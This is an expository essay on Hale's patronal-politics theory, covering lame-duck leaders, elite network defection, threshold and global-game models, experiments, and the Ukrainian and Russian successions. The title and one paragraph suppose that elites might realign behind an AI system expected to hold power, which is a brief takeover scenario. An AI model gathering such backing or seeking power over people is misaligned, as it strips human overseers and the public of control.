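# Lame-duck leaders and expected successors in patronal regimes, and whether elites would realign around a dominant AI

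## Patronal politics and the weakness of a departing leader

In patronal politics, people get what they need and protect what they have through personal connections to those who can reward or punish others. The political scientist Henry Hale developed the idea to explain the former Soviet states, where presidents who looked secure for years have lost much of their support as their departure approached. In Russia, for example, many regional governors helped President Boris Yeltsin win re-election in 1996. By 1998–99 Yeltsin was on the way out, and many of the same governors backed Yevgeny Primakov, a former prime minister whom Yeltsin had sacked and who was calling for the prosecution of key Yeltsin allies, as Hale (2005) recounts in *Interpreting the Color Revolutions and Prospects for Post-Soviet Democratization*.

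Yeltsin had the same constitutional powers both times. The governors weren't following a popular leader in 1996, either. A few months before that vote, his support was in the single digits and the Communist candidate was the favorite, according to *Russian Patronal Politics Beyond Putin* (Hale 2017). Hale attributes the difference to changed expectations. In 1996 people thought Yeltsin might well stay in power for another four years and be able to reward friends and punish enemies, but by 1999 few did. This case illustrates the theory but can't prove it, partly because Russia's 1998 financial crash also fell between the two elections.

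### The honest mayor

Patronalism is a condition in which people pursue political and economic aims mainly through personal exchanges of rewards and punishments rather than through impersonal rules or shared beliefs. Hale calls it a "social equilibrium", meaning that it sustains itself, because everyone expects everyone else to behave this way and anyone who behaves differently loses out.

Hale gives the example of a mayor who refuses to take part in patronal politics. She makes no payoffs, does not build up favours with powerful people above her, and never uses the resources of her office to pressure anyone. A company choosing where to build a factory has no connection to her, so it will probably take the factory and its jobs to another city whose mayor "plays ball". Her constituents, who needed those jobs, are likely to think her ineffective, perhaps incompetent, even if they sincerely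 hate corruption.

So public anger at corruption is not enough to end it. The mayor could safely be honest if the other mayors were too, but each of them faces the same choice. Many of the practices also seem decent to the people involved. An official on a tiny salary may take "gifts" to stay in the job and feed a family, and neighbours may regard a bureaucrat who does nothing for relatives and friends as selfish, as Hale (2014) points out in *Patronal Politics and the Great Power of Expectations*. Appointing a cousin as deputy makes sense if you expect a stranger to cheat you and no court to help.

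Patronalism differs from dictatorship. Hale considers Nazi Germany a non-patronal regime, and credits Lee Kuan Yew with breaking patronalism in Singapore while building an authoritarian government. Patronalism is also not limited to the former Soviet Union. In the book's *Introduction*, Hale (2014) mentions two American examples, the city machines of "Boss" Tweed in New York and the elder Richard Daley in Chicago. Connections matter in every society, but in a highly patronal one they usually outweigh law or conviction when they conflict.

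### Why networks fear the losing side

The main players in patronal politics are networks, chains of personal acquaintances that reach across state offices, firms, parties and media and act together in politics. The links can come from family, marriage, godparenthood, school or years in the same workplace. In Russia the strongest networks have grown out of big business (the "oligarchs"), the governors' regional machines and the state apparatus. Networks don't line up neatly with institutions, and former KGB officers, for instance, belong to networks that are bitter rivals.

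Hale adds that the bonds inside a network do not feel mercenary to the people who share them. A person can stay loyal to old friends while the whole group moves from one president to another, so the governors' switch need not have been purely cynical.

Networks in patronal societies switch sides because backing the loser is dangerous. In a country with reliable courts, a company can support the losing party and still keep its factories. A patronal president, however, can have a firm's licences revoked or its owner prosecuted for tax evasion, get a pliant court to strike a candidate off the ballot, cut off money to a region, or use compromising files from the security services. A new president's rivals may be shut out of government, and some may lose their assets or end up in exile or jail. The networks therefore want direct, personal access to whoever holds power, or at least to avoid having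 opposed the winner. They have policy preferences, but they routinely set these aside to avoid being on the losing side, as Hale (2016) argues in *25 Years after the USSR*.

Which side wins depends largely on which side the big networks join, and the networks all have to choose at about the same time, each guessing what the others will do. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. A patron can pay supporters and frighten opponents because enough networks supply the money, votes and enforcement, and they supply these because they expect the patron to remain able to pay and frighten. *Constitutions, Elections, and Regime Dynamics* (Hale, 2014) calls power "a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy", and a leader can also lose power because the networks expect it.

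The argument about expectations can be taken too far, because expectations need some basis. Hale gives popularity a large role here, since a network is safer to back if its leader can bring out voters and crowds. In a 2016 review of Hale's book *Patronal Politics*, the political scientist Thomas Remington admires the argument about expectations but thinks the model leaves out many sources of power in these systems and neglects how far formal procedures constrain behaviour in some post-Soviet countries and not in others.

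### One pyramid or several

The chief patron is the person, usually the president, around whom a country's main networks arrange themselves. Hale calls a system single-pyramid when nearly all the major networks are under one chief patron. Opposition parties may be legal in such a system, but their activists have trouble raising money, getting on television or even finding a hall to meet in, because nobody with something to lose wants to annoy the patron. The patron often doesn't have to give an order. Rivals inside the pyramid compete for the president's favour, with family members and old friends trying to push aside those who are merely partners.

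In a competing-pyramid system, the major networks split between two or more rival patrons of similar strength. Each side has an interest in protecting the other's critics, so critics get money and airtime. The result can be hard to tell from democracy. Hale accepts that Ukraine after 2004 was a democracy, though a very corrupt one, in which the balance between political machines did more than the law to preserve competition.

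Constitutions affect which of the two a country gets. Only one network can hold a presidency at a time, and everyone can see which one it is. That makes a strong presidency a focal point, where expectations converge without anyone having to agree on it. When a constitution divides power, for example between a president and a prime minister who answers to parliament, it is less obvious whom to line up behind. In 2015, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine were the only post-Soviet countries outside the Baltic that were freer than the Soviet Union had been in 1991, and all three had non-presidential constitutions. This is suggestive, but three countries are a small sample, and some of them adopted those constitutions because rival forces were already strong enough to insist on sharing power, as Ukraine did in the deal that ended the 2004 crisis.

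The regional bosses and business owners could unite against a president at any time, but their interests differ so much that a president can play them off against each other, as Yeltsin did in Russia and Leonid Kuchma did in Ukraine. This becomes much harder when everyone expects the president to be gone by a certain date.

### The lame duck and the regime cycle

A lame duck is a leader still in office whom others expect to leave and soon lose the power to reward or punish them. The leader's legal powers may be intact until the last day, but a governor deciding whether to defy the president also thinks about the years after the election. A threat of prosecution loses much of its force if the president will be gone before the case comes to trial, and a promised contract loses value for the same reason.

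Hale derives a regime cycle from this, in which countries move repeatedly between the two kinds of pyramid. The cycle begins when the networks gather around a president. This tends to be slow, since the president has to find a place for each network, mediate their quarrels, and avoid frightening so many of them at once that they revolt. The country looks more like an autocracy each year.

A president becomes a lame duck when people start to expect him to leave office. A term limit can create that expectation if the president seems likely to obey it, and so can illness. Kuchma faced both a term limit and evidence linking him to the murder of a journalist. By 2005 the presidents of Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan had all got around their term limits and stayed healthy enough that few people expected them to leave soon, and none had become a lame duck.

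Once the expectation spreads, the pyramid splits. Presidents try to prevent this by naming an heir, but they can name only one. Networks that competed for the old president's favour then have reason to fear that a rival's candidate will take everything, even if they support that candidate loyally. They also stand to gain if they defect and win. When Kuchma chose Viktor Yanukovych, a former governor of the Donetsk region, business and regional networks outside the Donetsk group had both reasons to defect.

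Elites (the people whose office, wealth or following lets them affect who rules) then fight hard over the succession, because the winner gets the presidency with all its informal powers. Rival oligarchs use their television stations to attack each other's candidates, and regional political machines get out the vote for one side and obstruct the other. Public support can help a side win, so elites also start to want crowds behind them. Hale places the "colour revolutions" of 2003–05 in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan at this point in the cycle.

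Finally, the networks regroup around the winner, often before the victory is official. Tatarstan's political machine, for example, was part of Yeltsin's coalition in 1996, but in August 1999 Tatarstan's president, Mintimer Shaimiev, led a bloc of governors into an alliance with the Kremlin's opponents (Lambroschini and Fossato 1999). On 22 December, three days after that alliance did badly in the parliamentary election, Shaimiev pledged support for the government of Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's chosen heir, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The new president then has the old president's tools and good reason to use them, including against people who obstruct reforms the president may sincerely want.

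The open phase lasts until the networks settle on a new chief patron, which can take a long time or almost none. When Turkmenistan's president died in 2006, the country's elites agreed on one so quickly that politics did not open up at all.

Hale supports his claim that the region oscillates with political-rights scores from the American organisation Freedom House, which run from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free). The average for the twelve non-Baltic states changed direction at least eleven times between 1991 and 2015, and overall it drifted less than one point towards autocracy. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because one country moving one point shifts the average by about 0.08, so several of the reversals could come from one or two countries. Hale himself acknowledges that the countries are out of step with one another. The histories of individual presidents are a better place to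 look for the cycle.

### From "patronal presidentialism" to *Patronal Politics*

Hale noticed the cycles before he developed a theory about them. In an interview excerpted on PONARS Eurasia's page *Patronalism in Eurasia*, he recalls seeing periods of intense contestation alternate with periods when all the major forces rallied around one leader, and concluding that the usual question of whether these countries were democracies or autocracies didn't fit what was happening. *World Politics* published the argument as *Regime Cycles* in October 2005, and a policy memo followed in December. These early pieces centred on "patronal presidentialism", a directly elected presidency with large formal powers and even larger informal ones, resting on patron-client ties and machine politics. In *Democracy or autocracy on the march* (2006), Hale described the colour revolutions as succession struggles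 at root, more than democratic breakthroughs.

Hale first developed the theory from the Russian case, so Russia illustrates it well but is a weak test of it. Testing the theory depends more on the other countries.

*Patronal Politics* appeared online in November 2014 and is dated 2015. It changes the order of explanation by starting with a social condition, patronalism, and treating a strong presidency as one of several things that help networks line up behind a single patron. It also covers far more cases. Frear (2016), in a review of the book, counts all twelve non-Baltic republics plus four breakaway territories, and praises Hale for not picking only the cases likely to fit. Popularity also has a more definite role. Hale (2014), in *Nonrevolution in Post-Soviet Presidential Systems*, finds that established presidential networks fell when a lame-duck president was also unpopular.

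Hale chose "patronal" over the older "patrimonial" and "neopatrimonial" because he wanted a word for material exchange. The older terms often also suggest authority that rests on kinship, territory or tradition. Networks with such roots might be more stable, and slower to abandon a departing leader, than networks that depend on exchange alone, but Hale left open how they would behave.

Both reviewers worry about how broadly the concept applies. Frear notes that it covers so much variety that a critic could call it a catch-all, but thinks Hale is careful about its limits. Remington asks a harder question: if these dynamics come from communism or its collapse, why don't we see them in China? Hale would presumably reply that patronalism is far older than communism and that the arrangement of institutions determines how it works. But then anyone applying the theory somewhere new has to show that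 people there depend on personal rewards and punishments, and that the law would not protect them if they backed the loser.

Ministers, security chiefs and company owners could similarly come to believe that an AI system would hold power next and be able to reward or punish them. They might then act as these networks do and begin to support it while the current leaders were still in office.

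## A model of elite coordination and its laboratory tests

Suppose each network can either stay with the incumbent or join the challenger. If it joins and the challenger wins, it is better off by b than if it had stayed. If the challenger loses, it is worse off by k. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses payoffs of this form to study coups, and the same payoffs describe a fight over a succession reasonably well.

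The amount b is the difference between how a new president would treat the networks that joined and those that did not, so it excludes anything he would give to everyone. A challenger who promised to treat everybody alike would give nobody a reason to take risks for him. The amount k is the incumbent's punishment, meaning the licences, contracts and freedom that a loyal network would keep and a disloyal one would lose. Both amounts are small where courts are reliable.

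Let q be the network's estimate of the challenger's chance of winning. If the network joins, it has a chance q of gaining b and a chance 1 − q of losing k. It should therefore join when q × b is larger than (1 − q) × k, which is when q is above k/(b + k).

The chance of success a network needs before it backs a challenge depends only on the ratio of what it would lose if the challenge failed to what it would gain if it succeeded. If the two are equal, the network needs a chance above 50%. If it would lose nine times as much as it would gain, it needs a chance above 90%. A president can therefore keep the support of people who would much prefer somebody else.

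### A term limit and an unpopular president

In an illustrative example, a network has a b of 4 and a k of 12, so its threshold is 12/16, or 0.75. The president is fairly popular, and the network gives the challenger a 0.4 chance. Because this is below the threshold, the network stays with the president.

Suppose a term limit approaches and people expect the president to obey it. He has only a few months left in which to punish anyone, so k falls to 4 and the threshold falls to 0.5. The network still stays with him because it puts the challenger's chance at 0.4. If there is no term limit but the president becomes unpopular, q rises to 0.6, and the network still stays because its threshold remains at 0.75. It joins the challenger only if the president is both unpopular and expected to leave soon.

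| | Threshold | q | Expected gain from joining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, no term limit | 0.75 | 0.4 | −5.6 | Stays |
| Popular, term limit | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.8 | Stays |
| Unpopular, no term limit | 0.75 | 0.6 | −2.4 | Stays |
| Unpopular, term limit | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.8 | Joins |

Hale's finding that established presidential networks fell when a lame-duck president was also unpopular fits this pattern. But the model doesn't require both conditions. If the term limit had cut k to 2, the threshold would have dropped to a third and the network would have left even a popular president. If unpopularity had raised q to 0.8, the network would have left without a term limit. The model shows how the two conditions could combine, but only real cases can establish whether they usually do.

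How far k falls also depends on who comes next, and the same heir can keep some networks loyal while driving others away. A president with a loyal heir can still make threats, because the heir would have a full term to carry them out. If the networks think the heir will probably win and remember who was disloyal, k may hardly fall at all. But k is the difference between how the heir would treat a loyal network and a disloyal one, so it is small for a network that expects the heir to squeeze it out whether or not it is loyal. Business networks outside Donetsk had reason to fear this when Kuchma chose Yanukovych.

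### How one defection leads to others

So far q has been fixed, but a network that defects brings the challenger money, votes or a television station. This makes the challenger more likely to win, and the other networks can see it happen.

A hypothetical country has ten networks, and the term limit has already lowered everyone's k. The first network, from the example, has a threshold of 0.50. The other nine have thresholds that rise from 0.62 to 0.94 in steps of 0.04. (The network at 0.94 would lose nearly sixteen times as much from a failed challenge as it would gain from a successful one.) All ten start with q at 0.60, and each defection raises q by 0.04.

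The first network leaves because 0.60 is above 0.50. Its departure raises q to 0.64, which is enough for the second to leave. That raises q to 0.68, which is enough for the third, and the process continues until q reaches 0.96 and the tenth network leaves. The president loses all ten networks, although nine would have stayed if no other network had left.

If the second network's threshold is 0.65 instead of 0.62, the first network still leaves and q still rises to 0.64, but that is too low for any of the others to follow. The president then has nine loyal networks to help him punish the one that left. The change raises the average threshold by only 0.003, and someone who had interviewed all ten network leaders at length could easily have missed it. Cascades like this are hard to predict even with good information about what everybody wants, and because they are easy to explain afterwards,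 there is reason to be careful with confident accounts of why a particular president fell.

Some networks may defect without waiting for others. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) describes a coordination game in which each player responds to its neighbours. When everyone follows the old convention, no one gains by switching alone, so change needs an outside push. A committed minority that switches regardless can provide it, and there is often a critical size above which the change spreads fast. In patronal politics, the most likely members of such a minority are networks that the president has already tried to destroy. They have little left to lose, so their k is close to zero.

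Each of the ten networks in the example reacts to the present value of q without considering what the others will do next. A more far-sighted network would leave at once if it foresaw a full cascade and stay if it foresaw the cascade stalling. Its decision would depend on how far ahead it expects the others to look.

### Why there are two equilibria

If all the networks choose at the same moment, the incumbent's strength can be measured by the share of them that would have to defect to bring him down. At 0.4, four of the ten networks would have to defect. If the value is zero or below, he falls whatever the networks do, and if it is above one, he survives whatever they do.

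With a strength of 0.4, a network that expects the others to stay will stay, because it would lose k by defecting alone. If it expects the others to leave, it will leave too, because it would gain b by doing so. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no network would want to change its choice given what the others are doing. The president's popularity, powers and money are the same in both. This is the strictest version of the self-fulfilling prophecy in *Constitutions, Elections, and Regime Dynamics*.

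This version is very hard to refute because it allows opposite outcomes in identical circumstances. It also doesn't explain why a term limit would matter. Cutting k from 12 to 4 leaves both equilibria in place, because everyone staying remains possible as long as anyone who defects alone loses something.

### How private information selects one outcome

In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proposed a solution, which they called global games. In a global game no player knows the incumbent's exact strength. Each has a slightly different private estimate, based perhaps on a talk with a general or an unpublished survey. Even a small amount of this uncertainty can leave only one equilibrium.

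If a network's information suggests that the incumbent will fall even without defections, it defects regardless of what it expects the others to do. A network with slightly better news about the incumbent knows that some of the others have probably seen worse news and will defect, so it defects too. The same argument then applies to networks with slightly better news still. A similar chain of reasoning runs the other way, starting with networks whose information suggests that the incumbent can't lose. The two chains meet at a single cutoff, and each network defects if its estimate of the incumbent's strength is below that cutoff.

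A short calculation gives the cutoff when private signals are very precise. A network exactly at the cutoff knows the incumbent's strength almost perfectly but doesn't know whether the other networks' estimates are slightly above or below its own. It should therefore treat every share of defectors, from none to all, as equally likely. If the strength at the cutoff is s, the chance that a share of at least s defects is 1 − s. The network is indifferent when this chance equals its threshold, k/(b + k). So s equals b/(b + k), and the incumbent falls when his strength is below this cutoff.

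In the example, b/(b + k) is 0.25 before the term limit begins to bind and 0.5 afterwards. An incumbent with a strength of 0.4 would survive before the limit binds and fall afterwards, with the same supporters and the same constitution. One with a strength of 0.6 would survive in both situations. If unpopularity lowered his strength from 0.6 to 0.4, he would again fall only if the term limit had also begun to bind.

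Baker and colleagues show that with nearly perfect signals of an incumbent's strength, everyone defects when it is below the cutoff and nobody does when it is above. An incumbent whose strength fell from 0.51 to 0.49 would go from having no defectors to losing everyone. People in real networks have much worse information, so a few would leave early by mistake, but visible loyalty is still poor evidence that a president is safe.

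Expectations still matter in a global game. An incumbent with a strength of 0.4 falls after the term limit because the networks can't count on one another to stay. But the stakes and the incumbent's strength determine these expectations, so a rumour that changed neither would have no effect. Expectations therefore play a weaker role than in a self-fulfilling prophecy. Whether a global game or a self-fulfilling prophecy better describes patronal politics depends largely on how much of elites' knowledge is private.

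### Presidencies, election dates and polls

The model has a single equilibrium only if private information is precise enough relative to public information. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on revolt, explains that a sufficiently precise public signal brings back the other equilibria. Such a signal also makes a coordinated attack possible, and its effect is out of proportion to the information it carries.

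A signal is public in this sense when everyone sees it and knows that everyone else has seen it. A governor who hears from a doctor that the president is ill learns something about the president. If the president instead collapses on live television, the governor also learns that every other governor watching is now thinking about the succession. *Crisis without Collapse* uses the same logic to argue that personalised media feeds protect governments without any censorship, because people no longer see the same things. This argument depends on the feeds containing no common signal of discontent, which seems less plausible for elites, who all watch the same appointments and meetings.

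A published poll is a public signal of the incumbent's strength, and so is an election, even a rigged one. Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, model an election with a non-binding result, which is the sum of the incumbent's popularity, fraud and random noise. After seeing the result, the incumbent decides whether to step down. If she stays, citizens decide whether to protest. Little and colleagues add that these "citizens" could equally be elites with the power to oust the regime.

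In the basic version of the model, people know how much fraud there was and can subtract it. A president who gets 60% of the vote when everyone expected 80% therefore reveals weakness, even though she officially won.

The model also shows how a rule that the loser must leave office could work even if no court would enforce it. When elections are informative and people are not too polarised, some election results could lead to either a large protest or a small one. The legal threshold, say 50% of the vote, can then settle which one happens. If everyone expects a large protest against a leader who stays on after getting less than half, she leaves and nobody has to protest. When those conditions fail, only one level of protest is possible for each result. A leader may still step down after a bad result, but the vote share at which she does so need not depend on the legal threshold.

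The 50% line serves here as a focal point, which helps people choose the same equilibrium when more than one is available. Unlike a poll, a focal point needn't carry any information about who is strong. A presidency can both coordinate people and inform them, since winning it is some evidence that a network is strong. *Formal Constitutions in Informal Politics* (2011), an article by Hale, therefore separates the presidency's "information effect" from its "focal effect".

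An election date also helps elites coordinate when to act. In an ordinary year, a governor who is tired of the president can't know whether the others will move this month or in two years, and moving alone is dangerous. As an election approaches, everybody has to choose within the same few months. In this model, a term limit therefore both lowers k and lets elites know years ahead when they will have to choose. Naming an heir has a similar double effect, since it gives elites another person to gather around while the president is still in office, which is half of the crown-prince problem.

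A prominent defection can be a signal. *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games*, a preliminary paper by Kyriazis and Lou (2022), studies a well-informed player who moves first, watched by followers who want the same outcome. The followers infer from the first move that conditions are good enough to join. If their own information is poor enough, only one equilibrium remains, and it is the best one for the group. The outcome is harder to predict when the informed first mover is the ruler, whose interests conflict with those of the others. Kyriazis and Lou cite earlier work by Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006) in which a policymaker's visible move allows several equilibria. A respected governor's defection might therefore decide what less informed networks do, while a president's show of strength could leave them as unsure as before.

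### What people do in the laboratory

Researchers can set b and k for volunteers in a laboratory, which they cannot do for real governors. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) compared groups that had public information about the payoffs with groups whose members had private signals. According to a later paper that built on this experiment, most players in both conditions used cutoffs, attacking only when their information about the payoffs was favorable enough. They were more cautious with private signals, although the theory implies the opposite for that game's payoffs.

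*Information quality and regime change*, the later paper, by Helland, Iachan and colleagues, reports an experiment with 160 students in Oslo, in sixteen groups of ten. In each of eight rounds, every student made ten choices between a safe payment of 20 units and a risky option that stood for attacking the regime. The risky option paid Y units, anywhere from 0 to 100, if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. A higher Y meant both a larger payment and a weaker regime. An attack needed five of the ten players when Y was 50, and two when Y was 68. The students didn't know Y, but half of the groups got private signals within 10 units of it and the other half within 20.

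In this game, fully rational players should attack more readily when their signals are noisier, because uncertainty raises the prize they can expect if the attack succeeds. Their cutoff for attacking should fall from 41.4 with precise signals to 37.8 with noisy ones. In the first round, the students were instead more cautious with noisy signals, with a cutoff of 42.8 compared with 37.1 for precise ones.

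The sample was small for this purpose, with eight groups in each condition. The evidence that noise made players more cautious is fairly weak (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test), but the evidence against the difference the theory implied is stronger (p = 0.03). Helland and colleagues mention that Szkup and Trevino found the same reversal in an experiment with two-player games, which makes it more credible. These numbers come from the working paper, and the journal version, *Information Quality and Regime Change* (2021), reports the same reversal. About nine in ten students behaved consistently with a sensible cutoff, which supports the basic idea that players use one.

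The researchers explain the reversal by limited reasoning. Some players assume that everyone else will attack, others assume that everyone else reasons that way, and few go further. In their estimates, 22% of the students are of the first type, 56% are of the second and 22% are fully rational. These shares are not very reliable, because they depend on an assumed level of risk aversion. If the players are assumed to be risk-neutral instead, 71% come out as fully rational. Another reason for caution is that the estimated rate of "errors" is 94%, although in this model even an error leans towards the option that pays better.

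With these payoffs, a president who hides an illness from elites should in theory fall sooner, but the students' behaviour suggests that hiding it would delay the fall. However, the students' cutoffs converged over the eight rounds, and governors have spent whole careers guessing who will win, so the students' behaviour may be a poor guide to theirs.

Other experiments test whether people reach the equilibrium the theory selects. Baker and colleagues cite Heinemann (2024) as finding only limited support for this. Rigos (2022) used a two-player investment game and slightly changed how the choice looked to participants. In one version, people gradually became more likely to invest as conditions improved. On average they played the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, which in a symmetric game like this means choosing what is best if the other player is equally likely to invest or not. In the other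 version, people switched abruptly, and average play came closer to the equilibrium that is best for both players. The theory allows several equilibria in that version, but Rigos found no support for them.

For two networks that can succeed only by defecting together, defecting is risk-dominant when b is larger than k. If b is 4, cutting k from 12 to 4 brings them exactly to the borderline. But if a change in presentation can move people from one equilibrium to another, a formula based only on payoffs leaves out something important.

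The theory has also concentrated on uncertainty about the incumbent's strength, but another kind of uncertainty may affect people more. *An Experimental Study Of Uncertainty In Coordination Games* (Ioannou and Makris, 2018) found that uncertainty about how many players were taking part influenced behaviour more than uncertainty about the underlying payoffs. A governor who can't tell how many networks are still free to choose might therefore be more affected than one who is unsure about the president's health.

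Real elites also learn much from people they know, and a newer experiment suggests that wrong beliefs can persist when people learn this way. Brocas and Carrillo (2025), in *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, gave noisy information to groups whose members shared a goal and could learn only from their neighbours. Agreement on the right action was less common in larger groups with fewer local connections and unevenly distributed signals, where small pockets of people held on to a wrong belief. The participants had no reason to deceive each other, but rival elite networks often do, so wrong beliefs would probably be at least as persistent among them.

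None of these experiments included an incumbent whose power to punish ends on a known date, so the lame-duck effect, the fall in the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5, has not been tested in the laboratory. A simple test could have groups play with a heavy penalty for failed attacks, announce that the penalty will shrink after a certain round, and see whether attacks begin before that round.

### Fitting the model to coups

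Baker and colleagues applied a global game to real attempts to remove governments. Their data cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021, or 10,764 country-years. Coup attempts took place in 839 of these, and 376 succeeded.

Their model has two stages. A coup attempt occurs whenever success would benefit the participants, and people then decide whether to join based on private signals about the regime's strength. The researchers set k to 1, so b measures the reward for success relative to the punishment for failure. The term limit in the example would then raise b from a third to 1, and the cutoff would again rise from 0.25 to 0.5. But they can't distinguish a milder punishment from a larger reward, which is a drawback because Hale's argument about lame ducks is mainly about the punishment.

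The clearest estimates are of the benefits of a coup. Higher income, faster growth, more democracy and a longer-lasting regime are all associated with lower estimated benefits, and therefore with fewer attempts. In a simulation, raising every country's democracy score by one standard deviation reduced the number of coups by about 7%. The estimates of regime strength are much less certain, since only years with an attempt provide information about it. Measures meant to prevent coups are even associated with weaker regimes, possibly because governments adopt them when they fear a coup.

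The participation figures give the most direct support to the idea that coups depend on coordination. None of the 198 attempts that the researchers classed as weak succeeded, while 71 of the 82 strong ones did. But the researchers had no head counts, so they assumed that coups labelled "conspiratorial" in the data involved under 10% of potential participants and that "popular" ones involved over 90%. Some of the relationship could also run from success to participation, because a winning coup may attract late supporters and look more popular than it was at the start.

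Better information made little difference to how many coups succeeded in the simulations. Its main effect was to reduce the number of failed coups with many participants from three to about one. These are far too few cases to support a general conclusion.

These estimates don't test whether people play a global game. Baker and colleagues assume that they do, with a single equilibrium, and then work out which benefits and strengths would best fit the coups that happened. They also assume that whether an attempt occurs depends only on the benefits, so plotters in the model try to overthrow strong regimes as readily as weak ones. This seems odd, since real plotters presumably think about their chances before they start.

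Coups are an imperfect stand-in for successions. The dataset defines a coup as an organised effort at "sudden and irregular removal", whereas a lame duck leaves on a publicly known date. Plotters usually need secrecy and can't rely on polls or public declarations to bring others in. They may be killed if they fail, while a governor who backs the wrong candidate can sometimes make peace with the winner. A succession may also have three or four serious candidates, and a cautious network can try to stay neutral or support two of them at once, which a game with only two choices doesn't allow.

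Baker and colleagues include the number of years a regime has lasted, but they also leave out the most relevant variables, which are how long its leader has left and whether there is an heir. Open defections before an election, like those of Yeltsin's governors, don't count as coup attempts, so they wouldn't appear in these data.

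## Post-Soviet presidents who fell and presidents who survived

The coup data leave out how long people expected a leader to stay. Hale organises his comparison of post-Soviet presidents around this expectation and the leader's popularity. The comparison covers the twelve non-Baltic republics and the breakaway territories of Abkhazia, South Ossetia, Transnistria and Nagorno-Karabakh. He considers these to be all the highly patronal places that the Soviet Union left behind.

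Hale counts a president as ousted when his network loses power. This includes Kuchma, who served out his term but whose chosen heir lost, and excludes Yeltsin, who resigned and was succeeded by his chosen heir. The comparison starts only after the first single-pyramid systems had formed, so it leaves out the early 1990s, when leaders such as Zviad Gamsakhurdia of Georgia fell before they had gathered the main networks around them.

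Some of the evidence that elites expected a president to leave is public and easy to date. Hale points out that Yeltsin, Eduard Shevardnadze of Georgia and Askar Akayev of Kyrgyzstan had all made clear before the decisive elections that they would obey their term limits. The relevant popularity can be the president's or the heir's, depending on who is running.

Within these limits, Hale finds that every ouster happened when the president was a lame duck and popular support was low. When either condition was missing, the president's network kept power.

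The survivors fall into three groups. Some presidents never became lame ducks, even though they let at least some opponents compete in the most important elections. Alyaksandr Lukashenka of Belarus, for example, removed his term limit by referendum in 2004. Others did become lame ducks, and elites sometimes split into openly competing pyramids, but the president or his heir was popular enough to win. This happened in Russia in 1999–2000 and in Azerbaijan in 2003, when the ailing president's son took over. The third group ruled Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, which came out of the Soviet break-up as outright dictatorships.

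Hale thinks full dictators are vulnerable too. But elections without a real opponent give elites no date on which to move together, so he expects elites to split at irregular times or when the dictator grows old. That expectation is so loose that these two countries are weak evidence for or against the theory.

Russia and similar countries are more informative. Hale finds that succession tensions often appeared there too, and sometimes became open fights. The contest seems to start because people expect the president to leave, and popularity has more influence on who wins.

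### Ukraine, 2000–04

Kuchma won a second term in November 1999 with the support of most of Ukraine's large business networks and regional machines. A year later his opponents released secret recordings from his office that linked him to the murder of the journalist Georgiy Gongadze. By 2002 his approval rating was in single digits (Lucan Way, *The Real Causes of the Color Revolutions*, 2008).

Some of Kuchma's allies left him during the scandal, including Yulia Tymoshenko, who had made a fortune in the gas trade, and Viktor Yushchenko, whom parliament removed as prime minister in April 2001. Petro Poroshenko, a confectionery manufacturer and later president, joined Yushchenko's side. Protesters spent months demanding Kuchma's resignation, but street violence in 2001 discredited them, and most of the networks stayed with him. Yushchenko's bloc, Our Ukraine, won the most votes in the 2002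 parliamentary election, but Kuchma's side still gathered enough deputies to elect his former chief of staff as speaker.

In November 2002 Kuchma made Viktor Yanukovych prime minister. The Constitutional Court ruled a year later that Kuchma could run again, but about 80% of Ukrainians didn't want him to continue, and he did not run. In April 2004 the parties that backed him named Yanukovych as their candidate. Kuchma had spent years balancing large business groups based in Donetsk, Dnipropetrovsk and Kyiv, and the next president would come from one of them.

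Hale identifies two sets of networks that backed Kuchma in 1999 and Yushchenko in 2004: regional elites in western Ukraine and businesses that competed with the Donetsk group. Both had reason to fear Yanukovych whether or not they backed him, and they could see how valuable it was to be close to those in power. In June 2004 the state sold Kryvorizhstal, the country's largest steel mill, to Rinat Akhmetov of Donetsk and Viktor Pinchuk, Kuchma's son-in-law, for about $800 million. After the revolution, the new government took the mill back and sold it for $4.8 billion.

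The largest business groups, including Pinchuk's, stayed with Yanukovych, at least officially. Yushchenko's money came mostly from the owners of somewhat smaller businesses. Way cites an estimate of over $100 million, which paid for campaign offices across the country, thousands of video cameras to record fraud, and the protest camp's tents and kitchens. Foreign donors, by contrast, supplied an estimated 2% of the resources of Pora, the best-known youth movement.

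Yushchenko fell ill with dioxin poisoning during the campaign, but he narrowly led the first round on 31 October. Anatoliy Kinakh, a former prime minister under Kuchma who headed the main industrialists' association, then endorsed him. In the run-off on 21 November, exit polls put Yushchenko ahead, but the electoral commission declared Yanukovych the winner by about three points.

Huge crowds filled the centre of Kyiv, and more of Kuchma's side defected. Kyiv's city council refused to recognise the result. Parliament declared it invalid on 27 November, and two days later Yanukovych's campaign manager, the banker Serhiy Tyhypko, resigned. The Supreme Court ordered a new run-off, which Yushchenko won on 26 December by 52% to 44%.

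The defections before the vote fit Hale's account well, because those networks took a risk while Kuchma still controlled the police, the courts and the tax service. The defections after 21 November are harder to interpret, because hundreds of thousands of people were in the streets by then, and a city councillor or campaign manager may have been reacting to them more than to Kuchma's approaching exit.

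Comparing 2001 with 2004 gives better evidence. Kuchma was very unpopular and faced mass protests both times, and he led the same state with the same security services. In 2001 he had more than three years left in which to punish people, and most of the networks stayed with him. In 2004 he had a few weeks. The comparison isn't perfect, because by 2004 the opposition was richer and better organised, and had learned to avoid violence. But part of that improvement came from networks that had left Kuchma since 2001.

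### Russia, 1999–2000

In a similar contest in Russia five years earlier, the outgoing president's side won. When Yeltsin made Putin prime minister in August 1999, only about 2% of Russians said they would vote for Putin as president. Many governors had joined the alliance behind Primakov, and NTV, a large private television channel, supported it. In September, bombs in apartment buildings killed about 300 people, and Putin sent the army back into Chechnya. By late November, more than 40% of voters supported him.

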